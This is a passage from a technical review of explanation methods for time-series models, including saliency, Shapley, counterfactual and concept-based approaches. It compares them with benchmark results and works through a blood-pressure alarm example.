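| Integrated gradients | 0.020 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.752 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.502 | 0.220 |
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.996 | 0.507 |

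The methods rank in opposite order in the two MIMIC-III columns. Both studies use a one-layer recurrent network to predict death from the same database, and both delete 50 cells. They differ in how they delete cells and in what they add up. WinIT scores a reading by replacing a run of readings that starts there, much as END does. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores a cell by the effect of moving its value away from zero, and Jang and colleagues' test sets cells to zero. Each test therefore resembles the method that ranks highest on it among the three. This resemblance can't fully explain the result, because integrated gradients also beat ExtremalMask, by 0.243 to 0.154, when Jang and colleagues replaced the deleted cells with averages.

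The artificial datasets also suit different methods. In the delayed spike data, the label changes partway through a recording, after the kind of delay WinIT was designed to handle. Each FreqShapes recording has a single label. The networks differ as well. Zheng and colleagues used a Transformer, which relates all timesteps to each other through attention.

Integrated gradients had a higher AUPRC than Dynamask and WinIT on all five datasets for which Zheng and colleagues report it, including one of heart recordings. The results on other measures were more mixed. On the SeqComb-UV dataset, Dynamask had the highest precision of the three, 0.878 against 0.816 for integrated gradients. But its recall was only 0.103, which means that it missed most of the pattern even though what it marked was mostly correct.

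The choice of replacement value affected Zheng and colleagues' rankings too. On an epilepsy dataset, they deleted the top 10% of cells and measured how well the model still performed, where lower is better. When they replaced those cells with average values, Dynamask came first at 0.816, ahead of their own method, TimeX++, at 0.845. With zeros, TimeX++ came first, at 0.355 against 0.361. They left integrated gradients and WinIT out of this test.

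In all three studies, the researchers' new method came first in the main comparison. The new method also came first in the MIMIC-III deletion results in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, where integrated gradients again beat Dynamask and TimeSHAP. Researchers choose tests that measure what they set out to improve, so the results for methods they had no reason to favour are often more informative.

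Fan and colleagues, who were not promoting a new method, tested six existing ones on three clinical tasks, with three networks for each task. The tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A method scores well if deleting the cells it ranks as important lowers the model's confidence and deleting the cells it ranks as unimportant does not. They also included a random ranking.

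Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine combinations, and Kernel SHAP beat it in seven. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three combinations, and GIM, a gradient method developed for language models, did worse in two. Chefer, which weights a network's attention by its gradients, works only on networks with attention. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where both could run, and was about 15 times faster.

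Fan and colleagues call these three methods too unreliable to trust. That judgment may be too harsh for LIME, because they used only 200 altered records per patient, whereas Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 on much smaller tables. But using more samples would take longer, and even with 200, LIME would need about 64 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task. Kernel SHAP would need about 300 hours. The study included no mask method, no windowed method and no version of TimeSHAP, so it can't resolve the disagreement among integrated gradients, Dynamask and WinIT.

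Tests are better at ruling out explanations than at choosing between those that pass. An analyst has no reason to use a map that does no better than a random ranking across several replacement values and both classes. If two maps both pass, the analyst should compare them using a test whose deletion resembles the intended use. For example, an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails partway through a run should overwrite everything after the failure, but should replace only one reading to learn the effect of a single bad reading.

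### A checklist for a valid comparison

- Explain the same output in both cases: the same class, the same prediction time or delay, and the same scale, either probability or log-odds.
- Compare raw scores only within one method, with the same baseline, blur or generator. Between methods, compare which inputs come top and in what order.
- Score the same units, whether cells, timesteps, variables or frequencies, and check how much of the past each method has merged.
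- For two moments, line up the readings by age as well as by clock time.
- Don't interpret the amount of highlighting if the user set it in advance. Fix the permitted error instead.
- Repeat each explanation, and retrain each model if the comparison is between models. Ignore differences no larger than those between repeats.
- Choose the deletion test before looking at the maps, try more than one replacement value, report each class separately and include a random ranking.

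## Getting from an explanation to a concrete change

Once an analyst trusts an explanation, someone still has to decide what to do. A recommendation needs four things:

- something that a person can still change
- the direction of the change
- its size
- a reason to think that the outcome will follow, and not only the model's output.

Most importance scores provide little of the information needed to recommend a change. Dynamask, for example, finds readings that are sufficient to keep the model's output the same, but a recommendation needs a change that would alter the output.

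### The alarm's next reading

The six readings behind the blood pressure alarm are in the past, so a nurse can influence only the next one. When it arrives, the window moves on by an hour. The alarm then compares 80, 80 and 68 with 64, 60 and the new reading, x:

index = 5 × [76 − (124 + x) / 3]

The alarm sounds above 50, and the index is exactly 50 when x is 74. The nurse therefore needs a reading at least 14 mmHg higher than the last one. To work this out, she has to know the formula, the limit and how the window moves, none of which appears in a saliency map. If the alarm were a black box, she could try several values instead. Next readings of 60, 65, 70 and 75 give indexes of 73.3, 65, 56.7 and 48.3, so the lowest reading that stops the alarm is between 70 and 75.

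This covers the first three requirements but not the fourth. A reading of 74 could come from successful treatment, or from an arm cuff placed below the heart, which raises the measured pressure without helping the patient.

The alarm will also stop if nobody does anything. If the pressure stays at 60, the index is 73.3 at hour 7, 53.3 at hour 8 and 20 at hour 9. By hour 11, all six readings in the window are 60 and the index is 0, though the patient is no better.

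### Why a score may not give the direction

An importance score can fail to show even whether an input should go up or down. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

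Integrated gradients and Shapley values, including TimeSHAP's, have both properties. Dynamask, FIT and WinIT are not complete in this sense, so the theorems don't cover them, but their scores don't show direction anyway.

Three invented alarms illustrate the problem. Each uses a single pressure reading, currently 60, with a baseline of 80. The output changes linearly between the values in the table.

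| Alarm | Output at 60 | Output at 65 | Output at 80 | Score for the reading of 60 | Effect of raising it to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 0 | 40 | +10 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 60 | −20 | −10 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the score as the output at 60 minus the output at 80. Alarms A and B have the same score, but raising the pressure from 60 to 65 mmHg lowers A's output and raises B's. Alarms A and C respond identically to this change, but their scores have opposite signs. The scores are correct, but they are of little use to someone who can only raise the pressure to 65, because they compare only the outputs at 60 and 80.

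The general result requires two assumptions. First, the input is continuous, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is considering. Second, for any model in the set of possible models, the set also contains models that behave the same within that range but follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks of moderate size can meet this second condition.

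Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the current input and any score, some model has both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't tell a model in which raising the input helps from one in which it does harm. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on every rule for turning scores into answers:

(lowest chance of a correct answer if raising the input helps) + (lowest chance if it harms) ≤ 1

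Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but the theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

The word "lowest" matters because it refers to the worst model in the set, and users often know enough to rule out the worst models. For example, anyone who knows that the original blood pressure alarm is a weighted sum can work out the right direction from its scores and baseline.

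To test whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five data tables and three image collections, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted the better direction about as well as chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

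The score can have the wrong sign even for simple models. The researchers proved that this happens between 25% and 50% of the time for a family of one-variable polynomials with random coefficients. None of their experiments used time series, so the error rate for a hospital or factory model is unknown.

Correlated inputs are another difficulty, because consecutive readings in a time series are usually correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary importance scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups of inputs.

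### Asking the model directly

The theorems leave a simple alternative, which is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate, L. Suppose an analyst tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one, looking for an effect of size ε. The chance of finding it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

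With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance with one input. For ten inputs that vary together, the researchers estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A recording with 1,440 cells therefore has far too many combinations to try them all, so the analyst needs a way to choose which changes to try. Importance scores can help with that choice, although they don't determine it.

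### From a score to a bias audit

Importance scores did lead to further action for the fraud detector that Bento and colleagues explained with TimeSHAP. The model detects account takeover, in which a criminal gains access to someone's bank account and moves money out. The data had about 20 million events, of which around 70% were logins, 20% were transactions, and 10% were "enrollments", such as a new device or a changed password. On test data, the model caught 79.9% of frauds with a false positive rate of 0.89%.

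Pruning shortened the explanation to cover about 10% of a flagged sequence's length, but the network still processed every event. The latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, so an analyst who checked only the flagged transaction would have missed more than half of what drove the alert.

In one sequence of 286 events, the flagged transaction contributed 0.001 to a fraud score of 0.84, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. The raw data showed that this earlier event was an enrollment, followed by a login and then transactions, a pattern fraud analysts recognised from other stolen accounts. The enrollment also came from a location new to the account. The scores identified the right events, but people had to look up what those events were and know what the sequence meant.

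In another sequence, one of the highest-scoring inputs described the IP address, but its value looked unremarkable because it was common throughout the data. Further checks showed that the address belonged to a cloud hosting company, a connection that experts confirmed was suspicious.

The scores also helped developers find a fault in the data. Two inputs scored zero in every sequence, which could have meant that the model ignored them or that the background values were badly chosen. The raw data showed that both inputs had the same constant value everywhere, which explained the zero scores.

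The most important finding was that the client's age had one of the highest average scores, 0.090. Age might have been a legitimate predictor, because older people are more often victims of this kind of fraud, so the score alone didn't prove discrimination. Bento and colleagues later ran a bias audit and found that the false positive rate was higher for older clients.

The TimeSHAP score gave Bento and colleagues a reason to audit the model, and the audit provided the evidence of harm. A routine comparison of error rates by age would have found the same problem without TimeSHAP. Neither the score nor the audit determined the remedy, such as removing age from the inputs or changing the alert threshold. That choice depends on how many more frauds the bank would accept in return for fewer false alarms. Bento and colleagues don't report changing the model.

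### Starting from the output you want

A counterfactual is an altered input for which the model gives a different output. Instead of asking which readings mattered, an analyst chooses the desired output and searches for a small change that produces it. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, survey these methods for time series classifiers. Many minimise some version of

loss(f(x′), target) + λ × distance(x, x′)

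Here x is the original series, x′ is the altered one, and f is the model. The first term is large when the model doesn't give the target output, the second is large when the series has changed a lot, and λ sets the balance between them. The altered series should also be plausible, meaning it looks like a recording that could occur.

The definition of a small change affects the answer. Lowering the blood pressure alarm's index from 80 to 50 takes a total of 18 mmHg of changes, which an algorithm can distribute in several ways:

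- Raise hour 6 from 60 to 78. This alters only one reading but creates a sudden jump.
- Raise hours 4, 5 and 6 by 6 mmHg each. This keeps the shape of the decline and reduces the fall from 16 to 10 mmHg.
- Lower the first three readings by 3 mmHg each and raise the last three by 3. This alters every reading slightly.

All three options are equally small if distance is the sum of the absolute changes. If it is the sum of their squares, the totals are 324, 108 and 54, so the algorithm will alter every reading. The second option is the easiest for a nurse to interpret, because it shows that the alarm would stay silent for a smaller fall.

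Schlegel and Seidl divide the methods into six families, each with a typical weakness.

| Family | How it finds a change | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Adjusts the values gradually to reduce the objective above | Spreads small edits over the whole series |
| Evolutionary | Mutates and combines many candidates, then keeps the best | Needs many model runs |
| Instance-based | Borrows parts of a real recording from another class | Depends on having a suitable recording |
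| Latent space | Edits a compressed version of the series and decodes it | Edits to the compressed version are hard to interpret |
| Segment-based | Replaces a connected stretch of the series | Can miss gradual trends |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these approaches | Is sensitive to its settings |

In their own tests, evolutionary methods altered as little as 10% of a series, while optimisation without additional constraints could alter more than 70%.

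### How M-CELS uses a saliency map

Some methods learn a saliency map as part of the search. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *M-CELS*, start with the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest recording in the training data from a different class. If there are more than two classes, they use the one that the model considers second most likely. The method then learns a number θ between 0 and 1 for every cell and blends the two recordings:

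altered cell = (1 − θ) × original cell + θ × neighbour's cell

A cell with θ = 0 keeps its original value, and one with θ = 1 takes the neighbour's. The algorithm adjusts the map to minimise the sum of three terms: one minus the probability of the target class, which favours a successful change; the average value of θ, which favours few edits; and the squared jumps in θ between consecutive timesteps, which favour connected stretches. Unlike an ordinary importance score, θ describes a specific edit, because the neighbour provides the edit's direction and size.

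Suppose the alarm's nearest unlike neighbour is a flat record of 80. A map with 0.9 at hour 6 and zero elsewhere changes the last reading to 78 and silences the alarm. A map with 0.375 at hours 4, 5 and 6 would also silence it, by changing those readings to 72.5, 70 and 67.5. But after its search, M-CELS sets every map value θ of 0.5 or less to zero to limit the number of edits. In the second case, this would restore the original record, and the alarm would sound again.

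Li and colleagues tested M-CELS on a convolutional network with seven datasets, each with several variables. On average, its counterfactuals had the highest target probability of the four methods compared and left the most data points unchanged. The one method that stayed closer to the original recordings usually failed to change the prediction.

### The August 2026 comparison

A newer comparison by Zheng and colleagues is much less favourable to M-CELS. They tested it on a Transformer alongside four other methods, including their own TimeX++. CoMTE replaces whole variables with those from a real recording of the target class, and AB-CF replaces the most informative segments. CONFETTI searches for stretches to replace while balancing several objectives. TimeX++ trains a network to produce the edits and confines them to the cells in a learned mask.

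The table shows results for heart recordings (ECG) and for brain recordings used to detect epilepsy. Success is the share of recordings for which the method obtained the target class.

| Method | ECG: success | ECG: cells changed | ECG: average change | Epilepsy: success | Epilepsy: cells changed | Epilepsy: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 100% | 0.275 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.633 |
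| AB-CF | 100% | 70.1% | 0.189 | 100% | 78.8% | 0.539 |
| M-CELS | 23.1% | 2.2% | 0.013 | 9.7% | 0.7% | 0.009 |
| CONFETTI | 97.7% | 28.7% | 0.080 | 79.8% | 33.4% | 0.212 |
| TimeX++ | 84.8% | 8.4% | 0.251 | 94.6% | 13.9% | 0.255 |

M-CELS made by far the smallest edits, but they usually failed to change the prediction. This may be due to the different network and data, the step that deletes small edits, or both. The choice of target class can't be the cause, because both datasets have only two classes.

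CoMTE always succeeded, but these recordings have only one variable, so replacing a variable means replacing the whole recording. A cardiologist would in effect receive a different patient's heartbeat, with no indication of which difference mattered. CONFETTI changed much less, but the model gave the altered heart recordings an average target probability of only 0.505, so most of them must have been close to the point where the prediction switches back.

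Zheng and colleagues describe TimeX++ as the best balance of these aims. It usually succeeded while changing few cells, but the changes were large. On the heart recordings, it altered only about one cell in twelve, yet its average change over all cells was nearly as big as CoMTE's. Its average squared change was 0.767, the highest of the five and about twice CoMTE's. None of the measures in the table shows whether a heart could produce the resulting signal.

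Once trained, TimeX++ was also more than 100 times faster than the other methods, which would help a developer who wants counterfactuals for thousands of recordings.

### An altered recording is not an action

Even a realistic counterfactual may require a change that nobody can make. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent in Interventions* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of why the model gave one output instead of another from a recommendation about what to do. An altered ECG can show a doctor what the model would have classified as normal, but a patient can't choose to have a different ECG, so a recommendation has to name something the patient can do, such as walking more.

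A search for recommendations should therefore choose among actions, not altered recordings. Chukwu and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which the algorithm looks for the cheapest feasible action that would change the model's output. In their example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes, this would take three steps:

1. Change something that the person controls, such as how much carbohydrate they eat at a certain time.
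2. Predict how their later blood glucose readings would respond.
3. Run the classifier on the resulting series.

Most counterfactual methods skip the second step and edit the glucose readings directly, as if a person could set each one separately. Chukwu and colleagues call this neglect of knock-on effects a "temporal blind spot". Accounting for these effects requires a causal model of how the body responds, which they acknowledge isn't always available.

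Simpler restrictions help in part. An analyst can specify which variables CoMTE may alter, and a method called CounTS separates factors that can change from those that can't. Another, TeRCE, expresses the change as a rule about events over time. But Schlegel and Seidl find that current methods rarely account for what a particular user can do. They also point out that past events are fixed, and that a change such as reducing a machine's vibration takes resources. A method can satisfy all of these limits and still recommend changing a symptom rather than its cause.

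People also carry out recommendations imprecisely. If the next reading is 74 mmHg, the alarm stays silent, but at 73 the index is 51.7 and the alarm goes off. Aiming for 80, where the index would be 40, would leave a margin.

Chukwu and colleagues tested how well counterfactuals tolerate such errors by adding random noise to them. They used four methods (CoMTE, AB-CF, Native Guide and TSEvo) on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset. With noise at 40% of the recording's typical variation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo still gave the desired class. In the same two tests, the model still classified more than 65% of the original recordings correctly when the noise was three times as strong. CoMTE's counterfactuals lost their effect more gradually.

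Under noise, counterfactuals from one class to the other were often more stable than those in the opposite direction, so some users would get more reliable advice than others.

Success rates also varied between studies. AB-CF failed for 40 of the 100 ECG200 recordings that Chukwu and colleagues tried, but it succeeded every time on the heart recordings in the August 2026 comparison. Anyone planning to use a counterfactual method should therefore test it on their own model and data, with a realistic amount of noise.

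### Changing named properties of a forecast

Forecasts have no class to switch, so a user needs another way to describe the desired result. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, suggest questions such as "How can we increase the trend of the forecast?" Their method changes a named property of the input, such as its average, maximum or trend, and measures what happens to a named property of the forecast. For each pair of properties, it calculates a change ratio:

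(property of new forecast − property of original forecast) / distance between new and original inputs

The method repeats this for several increases and decreases (from 1% to 10% in the experiments), reverses the sign for decreases, and averages the results. A positive ratio means that raising the input property raises the forecast property. Dividing by the size of the input change makes it possible to compare how effective different changes are.

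The blood pressure alarm shows why named properties can be easier to interpret than individual cells. Raising all six readings by 10 mmHg leaves the index at 80, so the alarm doesn't respond to the average level. Making the series fall by an additional 1 mmHg per hour raises the index by 15, which shows that the alarm responds to a decline.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to seven forecasting methods and ten datasets. For one model of shop transactions, increasing the input's average, variance or trend raised the forecast's maximum more effectively than increasing the input's own maximum. A user who saw only that the highest past value was important might have expected increasing that value to work best.

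PAX-TS can also examine individual timesteps. With 20 timesteps and six sizes of change, it needs about 120 forecasts from altered inputs. ShapTime, an earlier Shapley method, would need about a million to score all 20 timesteps individually, and it explains only the forecast's average.

These results can help developers choose a model. In 24 of the 60 classified combinations of model and dataset, the forecast depended mainly on the last input timestep. The average error in those cases was 96% of a naive forecast's error, so the models had learned little that was useful. For models with a clear seasonal pattern across the whole input, the average was 42% of the naive forecast's error.

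The method is less suited to helping a shop manager decide what to do. It alters past sales, which the manager can't change. A higher average could come from lower prices, more advertising or a holiday, and each would affect future sales differently, but the forecasting model receives only the sales figures. The ratios also come from changes of at most 10%, so they may not hold for larger ones. To turn the result into a plan, the manager would have to choose a specific action, estimate its effect on sales over the coming days, and run the forecast with those estimates.

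## Scoring named parts of the signal in place of timesteps

An analyst can describe a recording by a few named parts, such as a wave of the heartbeat or a trend, and compute one importance score for each part instead of for each cell or timestep. The explanation is still a list of numbers, but each number now gives the importance of something an expert might talk about.

For the blood pressure alarm, suppose the parts are:

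- the starting level, which is the mean of the first three readings (80 mmHg)
- the fall, which is the starting level minus the mean of the last three readings (16 mmHg).

Because the index is 5 times the fall, the fall gets all 80 points against a flat baseline and the starting level gets none, whether the baseline is 70 or 80. When TimeSHAP scored the six hours separately, the same change of baseline moved 50 points to the first three hours. The patient whose pressure fell from 120 also gets 80 for the fall, and the patient whose pressure rose by 16 mmHg gets −80, so a nurse could compare these scores directly.

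### The risk of choosing the wrong part

The scores are clear because the parts match the alarm's formula. With a neural network, the analyst has to guess which parts matter. Suppose the analyst had chosen the starting level and the lowest reading. To test combinations of the two, the analyst needs a way to rebuild a record from them. One way is to keep the proportions of the patient's decline, so that hours 4, 5 and 6 cover 60%, 80% and 100% of the distance from the starting level to the lowest reading. Then

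index = 4 × (starting level − lowest reading)

With a baseline of 80 for both parts, the lowest reading gets all 80 points. A nurse would wrongly conclude that the alarm responds to low pressure, since a patient whose pressure stays at 60 has an index of 0. For the patient whose pressure fell from 120 to 100, the lowest reading scores −80 and the starting level scores 160. In both cases the scores add up to the correct index, so checking the sum wouldn't catch the mistake.

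A different rebuilding rule would at least reveal a problem. If the analyst rebuilds the record as a sudden drop, 80, 80, 80, 60, 60, 60, its index is 100 instead of 80. The residual, 80 − 100 = −20, is the part of the output that the chosen parts fail to reproduce. A large residual means the description omits something the model uses, but a small one doesn't prove the parts are right, since the first rule had a residual of zero.

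### Trend, level and scale as parts

Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, score six properties of a recording with one variable. They extract the trend (a straight line), the bias (the average level) and the scale (the largest swing), then split what remains into slow changes, fast changes and the way the strength of the fast changes varies over time:

recording = trend + bias + scale × (slow changes + variation × fast changes)

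C-SHAP removes a property by replacing it with the same property from another recording, and averages the model's output over 100 recordings from the training data. Six properties have only 64 combinations, so the method can compute exact Shapley values.

For the alarm, the best-fitting straight line falls by 4.6 mmHg per hour and has an index of 68.6. Against a flat baseline, the trend would score 68.6, and the other properties would account for the remaining 11.4. "Trend" describes what the alarm measures well but imperfectly, because the alarm compares two halves of the record and doesn't fit a line.

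Jutte and colleagues tried C-SHAP on networks that use pressure readings to predict how many more cycles a simulated aircraft engine will run. The trend was the most important property. A map of timesteps for one of these predictions barely showed this, because it spread the importance over the whole recording. Other networks distinguished standing, walking, sitting and lying using a motion sensor above the knee. They relied mainly on bias and scale, which makes sense because the angle of the knee differs between postures and walking produces large swings. This agreement with intuition makes the explanations plausible, but Jutte and colleagues didn't measure how faithful they are to the networks.

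The result also depends on how the method divides the recording. For one movement recording, scale had the highest score. When the researchers instead used wavelets, which separate a signal's coarse outline from finer and finer detail, the outline scored highest and the component with the fast swings scored low. They suggest that the wavelets spread the size of the swings over several components. They chose settings such as window lengths by eye and note that extracting the properties in a different order could change the explanations significantly.

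### Parts that an algorithm finds

The properties that C-SHAP scores have no position in time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) scores blocks, each covering a group of related variables over one stretch of time. It groups statistically dependent variables using the training data, then cuts the recording for each group wherever the distribution of values shifts. To remove a block, it sets each variable in the block to that variable's average.

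Scoring blocks instead of individual cells greatly reduces the number of scores. A ten-second heart recording with 12 channels has 12,000 cells but only about 32 blocks. Some of the groups also make sense to a cardiologist, such as pairs of neighbouring chest electrodes.

Kim and Park compared their method with five other Shapley methods on four real datasets. On all four, removing the cells their method scored highest damaged predictions more than removing the top-scoring cells from any other method. On artificial data, its highlights overlapped with the true pattern by 0.403 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.324 for the next best method. The true patterns were themselves blocks of related variables, which Kim and Park acknowledge may have favoured their method.

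Their stock market example shows how little a reader may learn from a block's name. The model forecasts the next day's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Before a 3.63% drop in April 2022, the top block was the 10-day and 20-day moving averages over the last seven days, with a score of −0.009. On a calm day, the top block was the same two variables over the last ten days, with a score of −0.008. An investor would learn that recent moving averages lowered both forecasts, but not whether the averages were high or low, or why two very different days had similar explanations.

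*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of shapelets, which are short curves that help to tell classes apart. The learned shapelets also resemble stretches of real recordings and differ from one another. In a new recording, the method marks the stretches that match each shapelet and computes a Shapley value for each stretch. When it removes a stretch to compute these values, it fills the gap with a straight line to avoid sudden jumps at the edges.

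A straight line works better as a replacement for a brief spike than for a steady decline. If a straight line from 80 to 60 replaced the alarm's entire record, the index would still end at 60, so the replacement would keep most of the decline it was meant to remove.

ShapeX did well at finding known patterns. On heart recordings, the correct answer was the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's lower chambers activate. ShapeX reached an AUPRC of 0.723, compared with 0.660 for TimeX++. On four artificial datasets, its AUPRC averaged 58% higher than the next best method's. In a deletion test on 112 public datasets, Huang and colleagues hid the lowest-scoring timesteps first, and the model's performance fell least with ShapeX's scores.

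ShapeX describes its scores as causal, but they measure the effect on the model's output, not on the patient. A shapelet isn't yet a domain term, because an expert still has to recognise the curve and name it. ShapeX handles only one variable, and the user has to choose the number and length of the shapelets.

### Comparing a diseased wave with a healthy one

Averages and straight lines can produce signals that no heart would produce. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, redraw the removed part with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic signal step by step. They start from segments defined in advance, such as the waves of a heartbeat. For each segment, one diffusion model draws versions typical of patients with the disease, and another draws versions typical of healthy people. The score is

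log₂(average output with diseased versions) − log₂(average output with healthy versions)

A score of 1 means the model's predicted probability of disease is twice as high with diseased versions of the segment as with healthy ones.

The researchers compared these scores with a more conventional kind, in which a single generator trained on all patients redraws the segment to fit the rest of the recording. Because the rest of the recording still shows signs of the disease, this generator may draw another diseased segment.

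The two kinds of score sometimes had opposite signs. For a model that detects heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, the T wave (which appears as the lower chambers recover) had a negative conventional score in one channel and a positive causal score. For a model that predicts drought, precipitation had the strongest positive causal effect, but its conventional scores were often negative.

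Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff prefer the causal scores because they agree better with medical and meteorological research. That agreement is again evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The method also keeps the original boundaries between segments, so it can't properly replace a QRS complex that a disease has widened. A recording with one healthy wave among diseased ones may also be unlike any in the classifier's training data.

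### How GRAIL scores a heartbeat

GRAIL, the method of Menadjiev and colleagues, goes further by describing each region with named features. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the recording into regions. A heartbeat has a P wave (activation of the upper chambers), a QRS complex, a T wave and stretches of background.
2. Describe each region with a few features. The default set is its level, its slope, the size of its fluctuations, and the height and position of its main peak. A clinical set for heart recordings includes the width of the QRS complex.
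3. Choose which features to keep. Each of the others gets a random value from a reference group, by default recordings of the normal class.
4. Redraw each region from its features with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The new curve also has to join up with the readings on either side.
5. Run the model on the result, average over several random draws, and repeat for other combinations of features.

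GRAIL then computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for inputs that belong to groups. Here each region is a group of features. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe the Owen value as applying the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within them:

score of i = Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! (s − |K| − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(T, K and i) − v(T and K) ]

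There are m groups, and the group that contains i has s inputs. The sum runs over every set T of other groups, each included whole, and every set K of other inputs from i's group.

This means averaging over only those orders in which the members of a group come one after another. In the alarm display with a maximum of 60, the Shapley values of hours 4, 5 and 6 are 13.3, 20 and 26.7. If hours 4 and 5 form one group and hour 6 another, hour 6 can no longer come between the other two, which leaves four of the six orders. Hour 4 adds 20 points in three of them and nothing in the other, so it scores 15. Hour 5 scores 21.7 and hour 6 scores 23.3.

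The scores still add up to 60, but grouping has lowered the score for hour 6 by 3.3 points. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are "not directly comparable". If two hospitals divide heartbeats into regions differently, their scores can differ even if they use the same model and baseline.

Grouping also saves computation. *ShapBPT* (2026), a paper on explaining image models, gives an example with six inputs in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of an input in the first group requires eight comparisons, while the ordinary Shapley value requires 32.

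With Owen values, the scores of a region's features add up to the region's score. For one abnormal heartbeat, GRAIL attributed 5.70 in log-odds to the QRS complex, including 4.16 from its level, which was 4.9 standard deviations above normal. A score alone would not show the direction or size of the abnormality. The heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers and changes the shape of the QRS complex, so a cardiologist would expect this region to matter. The QRS complex ranked first in 31 of 40 such beats.

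A redrawn heartbeat loses some detail even when every feature keeps its value. GRAIL therefore gives each region one more part, a leftover that restores that detail. This makes the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, but much of the importance can end up in the leftovers. On FordA, the engine noise dataset, named features received only 18% of the total importance with GRAIL's default curves. With a rougher type of curve they received about half, but faithfulness fell from 0.864 to 0.790.

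### How faithful GRAIL's scores are

Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the scores and the model's actual responses when they removed each part. In the on-manifold test, they redrew the removed part with GRAIL's generator, and in the off-manifold test, they spliced in replacement values. The table compares GRAIL with the best of twelve competing methods in each test.

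| Dataset | Recordings | On-manifold: GRAIL | On-manifold: best competitor | Off-manifold: GRAIL | Off-manifold: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth (artificial) | 30 | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Mixed (artificial) | 30 | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 100 | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB (heart recordings) | 20 | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
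| FordA (engine noise) | 24 | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Wafer (chip factory sensors) | 24 | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL came first in every on-manifold test but trailed the best competitor in every off-manifold test. On Synth, its off-manifold correlation was negative, so the parts it ranked higher tended to matter slightly less. A version that finds its own regions did better on Wafer, with 0.774 on-manifold and 0.102 off-manifold.

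As in the MIMIC-III comparisons, each test favours methods that remove parts in the same way as the test, so Menadjiev and colleagues report both. Their results don't support their claim that GRAIL still does best on real data in the off-manifold test. On the ECG data, GRAIL scored 0.374, while C-SHAP scored 0.402 and WindowSHAP, which scores fixed windows of time, scored 0.517.

The comparison with GroupSegment-SHAP is also weak. Menadjiev and colleagues wrote their own version because they believed no code was available, although Kim and Park provide a link to theirs. The signals in these tests had only one channel, so there were no variables to group. All the samples are small. FordA and Wafer also have no regions marked by experts, so the results on them provide little evidence about explanations in domain terms.

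GRAIL's on-manifold scores depend on the quality of its generator. The researchers tested how often real readings fell within the generator's predicted ranges. On Synth and the ECG data, the predicted and actual frequencies differed by as much as 23 to 40 percentage points, so the generator's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. The generator also fitted Synth worse than the ECG data, even though GRAIL's on-manifold lead was much larger on Synth. In a separate run on Synth, replacing the Gaussian process with a small neural network lowered the on-manifold score from 0.662 to 0.610 and raised the off-manifold score from −0.092 to 0.335.

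GRAIL took a median of 12.6 seconds to explain one heartbeat. A neural network trained to imitate its scores took 0.035 seconds and had an on-manifold score of 0.776, compared with 0.828 for GRAIL.

### A patient's age on the same scale as the heartbeat

Clinical models often use fixed facts about a patient as well as a recording. GRAIL treats each fact as another part and scores it in the same units as the regions. Menadjiev and colleagues used this scoring to examine a model that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Cardiologists diagnose the condition mainly from the height of the QRS complex.

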